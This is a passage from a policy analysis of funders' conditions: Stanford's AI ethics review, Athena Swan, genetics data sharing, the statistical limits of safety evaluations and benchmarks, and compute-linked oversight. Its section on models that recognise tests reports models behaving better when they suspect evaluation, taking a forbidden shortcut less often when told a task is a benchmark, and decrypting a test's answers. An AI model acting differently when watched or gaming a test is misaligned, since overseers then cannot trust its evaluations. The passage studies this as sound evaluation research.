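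Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects about what they did with the comments, and people from 23 projects replied. All said they would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few replies, the margin of error on that 58% is wide, and Stanford University gives a range of 37% to 77%.

Interviews with 16 researchers produced a more modest result:

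| Effect on the project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Could name something they had changed | 4 |
| Expected an effect, but could not yet name a change | 6 |
| Saw no change | 5 |
| Might have changed something, but had already collected the data | 1 |

One of the four had made privacy the project's main research question. A funder would be pleased with that result, but the gap between four in 16 and 58% shows how much the findings depend on the question asked. A researcher can sincerely feel that a review influenced a project without being able to say how.

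This is weak evidence that the research changed. Nobody recorded what the researchers thought or did before the review, and there was no comparison group. A few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The people who ran the review also published the evaluation, though outside researchers did the interviews. Researchers who had just received money from HAI may have been reluctant to criticize its procedure.

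The interviews give some idea of how the review might work. One engineer's team didn't want to look foolish in front of the panel, so it planned to spend two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology". In the three-choice model, expert readers raise *q*, the chance of catching an empty answer. The penalty here was mostly embarrassment, which seems to have been enough for this team. A psychologist said the statement had prompted a conversation with a colleague about ethical problems in AI that were new to the psychologist.

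Other applicants wanted more help. An engineer found it hard to find faults in the team's own project and would have preferred specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher wanted advice on how serious each problem was and whether the benefits outweighed it. The instructions now list common risks with an example of how to deal with each. These examples may help future applicants think, but applicants may also copy them. One social scientist who wanted more structure warned that statements could start to look like filled-in templates.

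The review grew much larger, covering more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to a submission to NSF signed by several of the organisers (Stanford HAI, 2024). Concerns about bias came up in 80% of HAI projects and concerns about deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures describe what researchers and the panel discussed, and the submission includes no new measurement of whether projects changed.

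Its best example is a project to predict which new chemicals are toxic. While completing the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger precautions. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the review's staff for more help. The staff began developing guidance on misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers did far more than the condition required, which was only a statement and a reply. But one case can't show how common this is, and the organisers had a strong incentive to choose a favourable one.

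HAI could learn more by comparing each project's promises with what the researchers built. Bernstein and colleagues intended the annual grant report to include a check on the commitments. Stanford HAI's latest call, *2026 Seed Grants*, requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not require researchers to report whether they kept their ethical commitments. If nobody asks, researchers could fail to keep them, as happened at Oregon State University with many of the promises in data management plans that funders had approved.

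### Where the review has been copied

The review was still in force in 2026. HAI's call, with a deadline of 18 August, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, required a one-page statement, and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The requirement has lasted six years at the same funder, so it has probably been tolerable, but this doesn't show that it has spread elsewhere.

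The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that some researchers had asked the panel for a review even though the condition did not apply to them, but it did not say how many. Bernstein and colleagues had found that everyone the panel asked to respond said they would go through the review again without being required to. Among those whose proposals had passed straight through, 37% said they would do it only if they had to. Those asked to respond were perhaps more willing because they found the discussion useful, although their projects also had more obvious risks.

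The evidence from outside Stanford is thinner. Stanford's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), a brochure for the university's ethics programmes, describes the review as a model for several major technology companies. It adds that other Stanford programmes were exploring it and that the European Commission's ethics service was working with the university to learn about it. The brochure doesn't name the companies or describe what they adopted, so they might have copied the whole procedure or only a few questions. Universities use brochures like this to promote their own programmes, so the claim needs better support.

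Academics have also recommended the idea. *Vulnerability in research ethics* cites Stanford's review as a success and urges funders to require ethical reflection in proposals, research designs and final reports. This recommendation may lead to adoption, but it isn't an example of adoption.

NSF could spread the practice much further. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when reviewing proposals, and in 2024 the agency asked the public how to do this. The Stanford group suggested asking applicants about possible harms in the section where they already describe benefits to society, and adding one or two reviewers with relevant expertise. They thought this would take less time than setting up a separate panel.

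NSF planned to publish a new version of its guide for applicants in the 2026 financial year. According to UMBC's *NSF Policy Notice*, it has postponed this until the government finishes changing the general rules for federal grants, and is making smaller changes through separate notices. The delay removes one obvious opportunity to tell applicants about a new requirement. If NSF eventually adopts one, it will be hard to say how much Stanford contributed, because Congress had already told the agency to act.

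Stanford's review may have spread slowly because it takes a lot of skilled work. The team sought to analyse comments from 15 panel members, who would each have read about five seed grant proposals if they had shared them equally. These members came from fields as different as anthropology, medicine and computer science, and a smaller university might struggle to find such people. Different panels might also reach different conclusions. Prunkl and colleagues note that critics of ordinary ethics boards say their decisions are inconsistent, even though those boards have a narrower task. Stanford's panel members disagreed about how readily they should recommend rejecting a proposal.

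The statements are also mostly private. Stanford lets its own staff and students read some examples, but the researchers who wrote them asked the university not to make them public. Keeping them private may encourage honesty about risks, but researchers elsewhere can't copy a good statement and readers can't credit its authors, as they can with model cards, which are public.

Students may carry the practice further. A Stanford course on designing AI included a mock review for at least two years, according to The Stanford Daily. If graduates later asked the same questions at a company, the practice would have spread through professional norms, but nobody seems to have tracked whether they did.

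### A gender equality award as a ticket to funding

Athena Swan is a British scheme that gives universities and their departments bronze, silver and gold awards for work on gender equality. To apply, a department collects figures on its staff and students, identifies problems and writes a plan to fix them. Other academics and equality specialists judge the application. The scheme began in 2005 and was voluntary.

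In 2011, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, announced that the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the public funder of health research, did not expect to shortlist medical schools for some of its largest grants unless they held a silver award. Few held one at the time. The grants pay for research centres run jointly by universities and hospitals. The next competition was about five years away and worth more than £800 million, so medical schools had a strong reason to seek a silver award and time to prepare. Applications from medical schools rose sharply after the announcement.

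This is good evidence that a funder can get universities to seek a certificate, but it is much harder to establish whether women's careers improved as a result. Women's share of senior posts grew in these years, but it was also growing in subjects with no prospect of NIHR money. A fair test would compare medical schools with similar departments that faced no such condition, looking at promotions and pay as well as awards. Even then, a school that was already improving might have found it easier to win silver, which would make the award look more effective than it was.

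Staff complained that each application needed too much data and writing, and that women did much of this work. If so, a scheme meant to help women's careers was taking time they could have spent on research. An independent review in 2020 called for a simpler process, and the organisation that runs the scheme introduced a revised version the following year.

NIHR dropped the condition in September 2020, when the government was trying to reduce bureaucracy in research. Universities continued to apply for and renew awards under the scheme, although NIHR no longer required them. That fits Power's prediction that people who have become used to keeping auditable records will continue after the original reason has gone. But there are more mundane explanations too. Universities had already hired staff to prepare applications, and giving up an award might have suggested that they no longer cared about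 equality. Continued participation therefore doesn't show that academics had come to value the work.

Athena Swan also spread to departments and countries that the NIHR rule had never covered. In 2015 it opened to departments in the arts, humanities and social sciences, which had little to gain from medical research money. Australia started its own version the same year. Irish research funders later made an Athena Swan award a condition of eligibility for funding, so the condition spread as well as the award. But the scheme was already growing before 2011, and its organisers were promoting it. The NIHR rule probably made the award better known and more prestigious, but nobody can say how many of the later applicants would have joined without it.

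A funder could set up a similar award for AI safety and refuse computing time to departments without one. A pharmacy department might win silver for having a testing policy, a training course and a committee, yet its researchers could still release a model that nobody had tested on children's doses. The award would be useful mainly for getting departments to hire people who know how to run evaluations, and the funder would still need to check individual models.

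### How geneticists came to share data

Genetics is the most encouraging of the three cases because sharing became normal in much of the field. In the survey by Lawrimore and colleagues, for example, open data statements were far more common in *Nature Genetics* than in biomedical articles generally.

Colleagues, funders and journals encouraged geneticists to share DNA sequences, and public databases stored the data permanently. In 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequences online within 24 hours. Their funders then expected the laboratories to comply. Many journals would not publish an article about a sequence until its authors supplied the number that a database had issued for it.

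Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014), in *Codifying Collegiality*, asked American life scientists in 2013 which of these pressures had influenced them. The abstract refers to a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, but the methods section reports 1,165 completed questionnaires, a 41% response rate among eligible recipients. About six in ten came from genetics departments or had grants connected with the Human Genome Project or its successor institute at NIH. The team weighted the results to correct for this.

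| Influence | Scientists who said it encouraged them to share |
|---|---|
| NIH policies | 65% |
| Their advisers' practices | 58% |
| Norms in their field | 51% |
| Formal courses | 39% |
| Journal policies | 35% |
| Policies of other funders | 31–34% |

Among geneticists, 75% said NIH's policies had encouraged them. This high score may partly reflect how much these scientists depended on NIH, so it doesn't show that funders in general matter more than journals. Pham-Kanter and colleagues drew most of their sample from the 100 institutions, and the kinds of department, that received the most NIH money. Many respondents may never have had a grant from NSF or a charity, so those funders' rules could hardly have influenced them. A funder that supplies most of a field's money can expect more attention than one that supplies a little.

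The low score for journals is more surprising, since almost all academics publish in them. Fifty-five percent of the scientists said that journal policies had no influence on their sharing, yet about nine in ten said they always submitted data when a journal required it. Pham-Kanter and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scientists may have intended to share their data anyway, or they may have sent files so disorganised that they didn't regard this as real sharing. We can't tell these explanations apart from the survey, because nobody inspected the files.

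The survey's results on infrastructure don't belong in the same table because they come from a different question, which was whether online supplements and public archives had helped or hindered the scientists' own research. Supplements had helped 58%, data archives about a third, and archives for biological materials 40%. A scientist might find it easy to deposit data in an archive but never need anyone else's data from it. The abstract's claim that archives and supplements had a large effect on data sharing is therefore stronger than these answers support.

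### Compliance without much punishment

The NIH required researchers who ran genome-wide association studies with its funding to put the data in an NIH database. These studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease. Of the 124 survey respondents who had recently worked on such a study, 75% said they had been required to deposit data, and 96% of those said they had done so.

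NIH gave researchers who deposited their data a 12-month period in which only they and their collaborators could publish work based on it, although others could already see the data. Of those who deposited data, 77% submitted their first paper within that time. The exclusive period removed one of the main reasons for keeping data private, the fear that someone else would publish first. NIH ended it in a broader policy that took effect in 2015, and Pham-Kanter and colleagues warned that this might make researchers slower to share.

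Scientists rarely punished colleagues who refused to share. Only 4% had complained to a funder, journal or professional association. Another 17% had stopped working with someone over a refusal, and 5% had refused to share their own data in return. Funders and journals can impose penalties without a complaint, so scientists who broke the rules may still have been penalized. But with so few complaints, fear of being reported is unlikely to explain the high compliance.

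Grant reviewers weren't especially strict about data-sharing plans either. Of 735 respondents who had recently reviewed proposals for federal agencies, 30% said the plans had not mattered at all in their assessment, and 27% called them important or very important. Reviewers for the British computing call might differ just as widely over its ethics section.

The same scientists complied much less with rules on material transfer agreements, the contracts that set out what another laboratory may do with samples or data. Universities often require these agreements, but 24% of respondents said that they sometimes or always shared without a required one, and another 9% didn't know their university's policy. Of those who had broken the rule, 85% said the time an agreement took was an important reason, 82% mentioned red tape, and only 48% objected to the restrictions on principle.

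The same people mostly followed a rule that asked for one deposit in a known place and often ignored one that required a new negotiation each time, so differences in character or training can't explain the gap. In the three-choice model, ignoring the contract saves hours and the chance of getting caught is small. But the deposit rule also supported sharing, which scientists generally approve of, while the contract restricted it. Both the effort required and the purpose of the rule probably mattered.

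The high compliance figures are also self-reported. People tend to underreport behaviour that their colleagues disapprove of, even in anonymous surveys, and scientists who ignore data requests may also ignore questionnaires. When other researchers requested data that authors had offered to share, few authors sent any. Depositing a file once is easier than answering every request, so both results could be right, but the survey's 96% is probably too high.

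### A rule that protects people who already share

Pham-Kanter and colleagues offer an economic explanation of why a general rule might work even with little punishment. A scientist who shares data when nobody else does gives competitors an advantage and gets nothing back. If everyone must share, the scientist loses less and gains access to other people's data. Some researchers who were unwilling to share alone may therefore welcome a rule that requires everyone to share.

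The same argument could apply to safety evaluations. If the pharmacy group reports 31 unsafe answers and its rivals publish no tests, a hospital may choose a rival's model that is more dangerous. If every group has to report results on the same questions, the hospital can compare them, and an honest group no longer suffers for being the only one to admit mistakes. But a funder can require this only of the projects it pays for, so the pharmacy group would still look worse than a company that had published nothing.

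The explanation also helps with a puzzle about crowding out. Someone who already shared voluntarily might resent a new rule but also be relieved that others now have to share. The survey didn't measure either feeling directly.

The agreement that the leaders of one very large project reached at the Bermuda meeting did not immediately change how other geneticists behaved. In a survey in 2000, four years after the meeting, 44% of geneticists said they had withheld data in the previous three years, compared with 32% of other life scientists. Geneticists may have received more requests. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat later sharing as proof that geneticists were unusually open to begin with.

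### What spread, and by which route

| Case | What the funder required | Use by people it didn't bind | Likely routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | A statement, and a panel's approval before it released the money | Some voluntary reviews and a course exercise, but no outside adopter that the university has named | Imitation and teaching |
| Athena Swan | A silver award to compete for certain grants | Departments outside medicine and universities abroad | Reputation, imitation and other funders' rules |
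| Genetics data | Deposit in a public database | Sharing became routine in much of the field | Funders, journals, training and scientists' own agreements |

Genetics is the case where a practice most plausibly spread, but also the one where the funder's contribution is hardest to isolate. The 58% of scientists who credited their advisers may have been following professional norms, but many of those advisers had NIH grants and may have started sharing because NIH told them to. Journals could require a database number only because someone had paid for the database, and in the United States NIH largely did. NIH's influence may therefore be larger than its own score in the survey suggests. However, leading geneticists had also agreed among themselves to release data rapidly, so some scientists who seemed to be complying with NIH may have been following their colleagues.

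A study could separate these explanations by comparing geneticists with and without NIH money, in the same subfield and journals, before and after a new NIH rule. If only the NIH-funded group changed, the rule would be the likely cause. If both groups changed together, the journals or the field's norms would be more likely causes, or the rule's effect might have spread to the other group too quickly for the comparison to detect. The Pham-Kanter survey measured opinions at only one time, so it can't provide this test.

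Athena Swan has a clearer beginning and end, because NIHR announced its funding condition in 2011 and dropped it in 2020. The rise in applications from medical schools after 2011 is hard to explain without that condition. It is much harder to interpret why applications continued after 2020, because other funders still expected some evidence of work on equality and departments compared themselves with their neighbours.

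Stanford's review has had less time to spread than the others, and interest in AI ethics grew rapidly during its first few years. If a dozen universities introduce similar reviews by 2030, they may be copying Stanford, responding to Congress or reacting to the same public worries. Funders could help distinguish these explanations by asking new adopters where they got the idea and which parts they changed.

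The two practices that spread further produced something other people wanted. Scientists could use a sequence in a public database for their own research, and a university could put an Athena Swan logo on its job advertisements. Stanford's statements mainly help the researchers who write them and the panel that reads them. A good safety test for medical models would be more like the database, because the next pharmacy group could run it instead of building its own. A completed evaluation of one model would be less reusable, though a hospital choosing a model would still want to read it.

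None of these three cases is typical, because people remember and study the conditions that became prominent, while a small funder's forgotten form leaves little to examine. The share of all funding conditions that spread beyond the people they bind is therefore probably lower than these cases suggest.

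## What a completed safety evaluation shows

Even if a funder's condition gets every group to test its models honestly before release, the funder still has to work out how much the results show about safety. That depends on which and how many questions the groups asked, who marked the answers, and whether a model behaves the same way in tests as with real users.

### From a worry to a claim

An evaluation starts with a worry, for example that a model will tell a parent to give a child too much paracetamol. Researchers turn the worry into a set of test questions, mark the answers and add up a score. They then use the score to claim something about how the model will behave in use. Each step can go wrong, as it might for the pharmacy group:

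| Step | What the group does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Looks for dangerous advice on children's doses | Nobody defines "dangerous", so one pharmacist counts every error and the other counts only overdoses |
| Test set | Writes 100 questions | Every question gives the child's weight, which parents often leave out |
| Score | Marks each answer safe or unsafe | A slightly low dose counts the same as a tenfold overdose |
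| Claim | Writes that families can use the model safely | The group tested only single questions in English |

Such problems are common in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers share. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Most of the articles defined what their benchmarks measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The test questions came only from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and partly from such data in another 27%. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing results.

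*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks. Only 34% listed the risks they left out. Most used a simple pass or fail rate, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harms.

### No harmful answers in 100 questions

Suppose the pharmacists retrain their model, put 100 new questions to it and get no dangerous answers. If the model answers questions of this kind dangerously with probability *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^100. At *p* = 3%, that chance is just under 5%. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which it equals exactly 5%:

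1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If a model gives no dangerous answers in a test, dividing three by the number of questions gives a rough upper limit on its true rate of dangerous answers. Here the true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of almost 3%. At that rate, if parents asked the model 10,000 similar questions a month, it would give about 300 dangerous answers.

With 1,000 questions and no dangerous answers, the bound drops to 0.3%, or about 30 dangerous answers a month. The larger test is much better at catching a model that fails occasionally:

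| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of a clean result, 100 questions | Chance of a clean result, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Evaluations still can't reliably detect very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many questions are needed to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%. It takes 299 if the model fails 1% of the time, about 3,000 if it fails 0.1% of the time, and about 30,000 if it fails 0.01% of the time. A university group could write and mark 299 questions, but would struggle with 30,000.

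These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the pharmacists reached 1,000 by writing ten versions of each of 100 questions, a model that got one version right would probably get the others right. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 526 independent ones if the correlation is only 0.1, and to 100 if it is perfect.

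Asking the same question again is also useful because a model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small Llama model with the majority verdict from 20 attempts at each prompt. The single answer differed from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three answers cut this to about 5%. For children's doses, even the majority verdict is too lenient, since one overdose in 20 attempts would be alarming.

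Adding test questions doesn't help if they are all clearly worded and real parents' questions are muddled. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, and a test of deliberate misuse should look different. But the pharmacists are worried about ordinary parents, so they would do better to use a random sample of questions that parents have really asked.

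They could also put the same questions to a model they know gives bad advice on doses. If that model passed too, a clean result would mean very little. Kaur notes that laboratories often have such models but hardly ever report their scores.

A funder should at least ask how many questions the evaluation included. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% may not even mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it down.

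### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Many groups would use a ready-made benchmark instead of writing their own questions, but there is evidence that this can mislead people. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the more able models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it was −0.67, so the more able models tended to do worse.

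A score with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that knows more pharmacology may well give fewer dangerous doses. But if the pharmacists' score improves because they started from a better model this year, the improvement isn't evidence about their safety work. This is another reason to test the original model too.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by testing whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning mostly agreed. Benchmarks of bias, or of whether models refuse harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. In one well-known bias test, a question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may miss this because it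 reasons badly rather than because it is biased. Accuracy on that test tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked scores on other bias benchmarks.

A word like "bias" can cover several different problems, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. For a funder, though, the practical result is much the same as if they were, because two groups could both report a good score for bias after testing for different things.

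The marking matters too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks and marked the answers to each one's questions with all five marking schemes. These are the results for one set of questions, averaged over 13 models. The answers were identical each time:

| Marking scheme | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (the set's own scheme) | 97% |
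| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The strictest scheme counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the most lenient counts only answers that contain specific harmful details. Both are defensible, so a group could choose the lenient one without cheating. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that a rule requiring evaluations without defining valid evidence leaves developers free to make this kind of choice.

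The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks whichever questions and marking scheme the evaluation used. Models fine-tuned for a particular field changed rank the most. Meditron3, a medical model, moved by up to six places out of 13. The sample is small, but the pharmacy group's model is of this type, so a funder shouldn't read much into its rank.

A funder can ask about these problems before it funds a project. The AI company Thinking Machines, in its *Safety Research Grants*, scores proposals for new evaluations partly on how well their metrics capture what they are meant to measure.

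### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave better when it detects a test, as drivers do when they see a police car. Many models can detect tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They measured roughly how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each major company did best.

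The small models that universities often fine-tune are worse at recognizing when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 24 of 37 open models beat chance, and the best scored 0.71. Models with two billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. Some of the better models seem to have reacted to the format of test questions, since their scores fell sharply when the researchers varied format and purpose separately. But open models are changing quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from hardly ever noticing tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

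It is less clear how much this affects their behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess the response, the models complied with 13% of harmful requests, down from 18%. Telling them that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more, to 12%, so they weren't simply behaving better for the grader. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting studies, including one in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested barely changed its answers.

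Some recent results from stronger models are more worrying. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, it did so in 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. A funder that saw only the 7% figure would have badly misjudged Fable 5.2, though the experiment covered a single task and peralice calls the work very tentative.

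Reading a model's answers is not a reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no hint of it. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. For the pharmacists, the simplest precaution is again to use parents' real questions, which look less like a test.

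### Which projects need an evaluation

The pharmacy group is releasing a model that strangers will talk to, which is the easiest case for a safety evaluation. Many academic AI projects are different, and the same form would suit some of them badly:

| Project | Safety evaluation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A released model | Informative if the questions resemble its likely use | Informative, especially about limits and how the group tested it |
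| A dataset | Rarely informative by itself | The most useful requirement |
| An agent | Informative if it tests actions | Useful for recording what the agent may do without approval |
| A theoretical paper | Usually uninformative | Usually uninformative |
| An existing AI tool used in a biology laboratory | Rarely informative | Useful for recording the version and how the laboratory checked the results |
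| A new tool for designing molecules | Informative, but only if specialists do it | Useful, though some details may be too dangerous to publish |

A group that releases a model for anyone to download should also consider what others could turn it into by training it further and removing its safeguards. A university group is well placed to check this because it can examine and retrain its own model, and it can let outside testers do the same. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside testers are more likely to miss dangerous abilities when a company lets them only send questions and read the answers.

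A dataset has no behavior to evaluate until somebody trains a model on it, and that behavior depends on the model. Later users learn more from a datasheet that lists sources, consent and gaps than they would from a score.

Agents are models that can take actions, such as running code or moving a robot arm. An agent can refuse a dangerous request in conversation and still carry out a dangerous step during a long task, so the group has to test it on tasks. In simulated tasks, a model may act more safely because it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, one DeepSeek model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since the more obvious tests may also have had more obvious hazards. Agents can also cheat in ways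 a chatbot can't. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

A proof about how fast an algorithm learns gives researchers nothing to test, and requiring a form for it would produce empty statements like those some theorists wrote for NeurIPS. A funder could exempt such work by asking only whether the project will release a model, data or code. Researchers should still discuss the risk when a theory has an obvious misuse, such as a general method for defeating safety filters, even if they have no model to evaluate.

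In biology, the important distinction is between using a tool and making one. A laboratory that uses an existing program to predict an enzyme's shape needs to check the prediction, as it would in any research. But if the laboratory releases a new tool for designing molecules, it may have created something others could misuse, like the toxicity predictor in Stanford's ethics review. A benchmark of harmful chatbot questions would not detect this risk, so the laboratory needs specialists to test the tool.

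### Whether imperfect evaluations are worth requiring

Even a crude test catches gross failures. If a model gives dangerous answers 10% of the time, it has only a 4% chance of getting through 30 suitable questions without giving one. The pharmacists could write 30 questions and mark the answers in a day or two, but they might never do so unless the funder required it. They would also learn something about writing tests that they could use on their next model.

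Publishing the questions and answers, rather than only a score, lets other people check the marking or apply a stricter standard, just as Khan and Hadfield-Menell marked the same answers in five ways.

The main objection is that a good result may give false assurance. A hospital that sees "no harmful answers" may stop having a pharmacist check the model's advice, and its patients could end up less safe than if nobody had tested the model. Warnings in the small print may not prevent this. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind, among others, has reported part of a bias benchmark as a measure of safety, although its creators included that part only for comparison. None of these studies measured how often users relax their checks after seeing a good score, so the size of the danger is unknown.

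Kaur compares the situation to early drug trials, in which doctors concluded that a drug was safe because a few patients had no side effects. Medical researchers responded by working out how much a trial of a given size could show, and they kept running trials. A funder could do something similar at almost no cost by controlling how the claim is worded. The pharmacists would then state in their model card that the model gave no dangerous answers to 100 typed questions about children's doses, that two pharmacists marked the answers, and that the true rate of dangerous answers to similar questions could be as high as 3%. A hospital that read this would have a good reason to keep its own pharmacist checking.

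## Making compute conditional on safety work

The idea of attaching safety conditions to public computing time dates back to at least 2022, when two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, told the task force planning NAIRR that users who received more computing time should accept more scrutiny.

In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed that small users describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. Large users might have to follow the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and bring in outside auditors or a red team, which attacks a model to find its faults. Large users might also let a few dozen researchers try the model early and pay a bounty for any flaw found.

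Five weeks later, Heim and Anderljung (2022) sent similar advice to the British government in *Future of Compute Review*. They also asked whether researchers would be better off with money instead of computing time. This matters for safety conditions because a group with money can buy computing time anywhere, so the funder can't withhold it.

In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues complained that the review lacked an adequate plan for responsible use and again asked for tiers of access. Anyone wanting more compute time would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review (GovAI, 2023). GovAI recommended the same principle for companies, "more compute, more responsibility", to the White House's science office in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information*.

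In a footnote to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that subsidised compute needs oversight. They support giving academics more computing time and expect the overwhelming majority to use it well, but warn that poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. The rest of the paper explains why compute is convenient to control. The operators of a supercomputer centre already know who is using the machine and for how many hours, and they can lock users out, whereas nobody can cut off access to an algorithm once it is public.

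More recently, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, recommended exploring conditions on access to public compute, along with extra support so that a wide range of organisations could benefit.

Except for the institute's, these proposals come from a small group of people. Four of the five people who signed the 2023 response also co-wrote the 2024 paper. All of the proposals are arguments for a policy, and none includes results from trying it.

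### Which projects a size threshold would catch

GovAI's tiers depend on size, so a funder would have to choose a numerical cutoff. Regulators usually count operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model, whereas supercomputer centres count GPU hours. If a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one GPU hour gives 1.44 × 10^18 operations, though the real figure depends on the chip and the software.

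| Allocation | Operations, if all go into one model | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU hours, the most a Gateway project can request | 1.4 × 10^22 | 14% | 0.14% |
| 50,000, the least in the *AI open access call* | 7.2 × 10^22 | 72% | 0.7% |
| 1.4 million, the most in that call | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20 times | 20% |
| 8 million, the whole call | 1.2 × 10^25 | 115 times | 115% |

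The two thresholds in the table come from the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At the assumed rate, that takes about 69,000 GPU hours. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or 6.9 million GPU hours. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the AI Act Service Desk's current text of *Article 51* keeps the 10^25 figure.

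A developer above the lower threshold must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only models with systemic risk need a safety evaluation. If the largest project in the British call spent all its computing hours on one model, that model would reach a fifth of the higher threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the largest models.

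The lower threshold would also not cover many academic projects. Most of the British call's priority areas are in the natural sciences, and the Commission says that a model built only to simulate physical systems is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' eight reference models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. That is roughly 52,000 to 450,000 GPU hours, so a mid-sized project in the call could still build a small general-purpose language model from scratch.

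The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. A Gateway project could have passed that with about 7,000 of its 10,000 hours. The Commission explained the change by noting that its draft had covered several smaller models that academics and nonprofits had trained purely for research, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. So it set the new threshold partly to exclude the kind of model that a university funder would want to reach.

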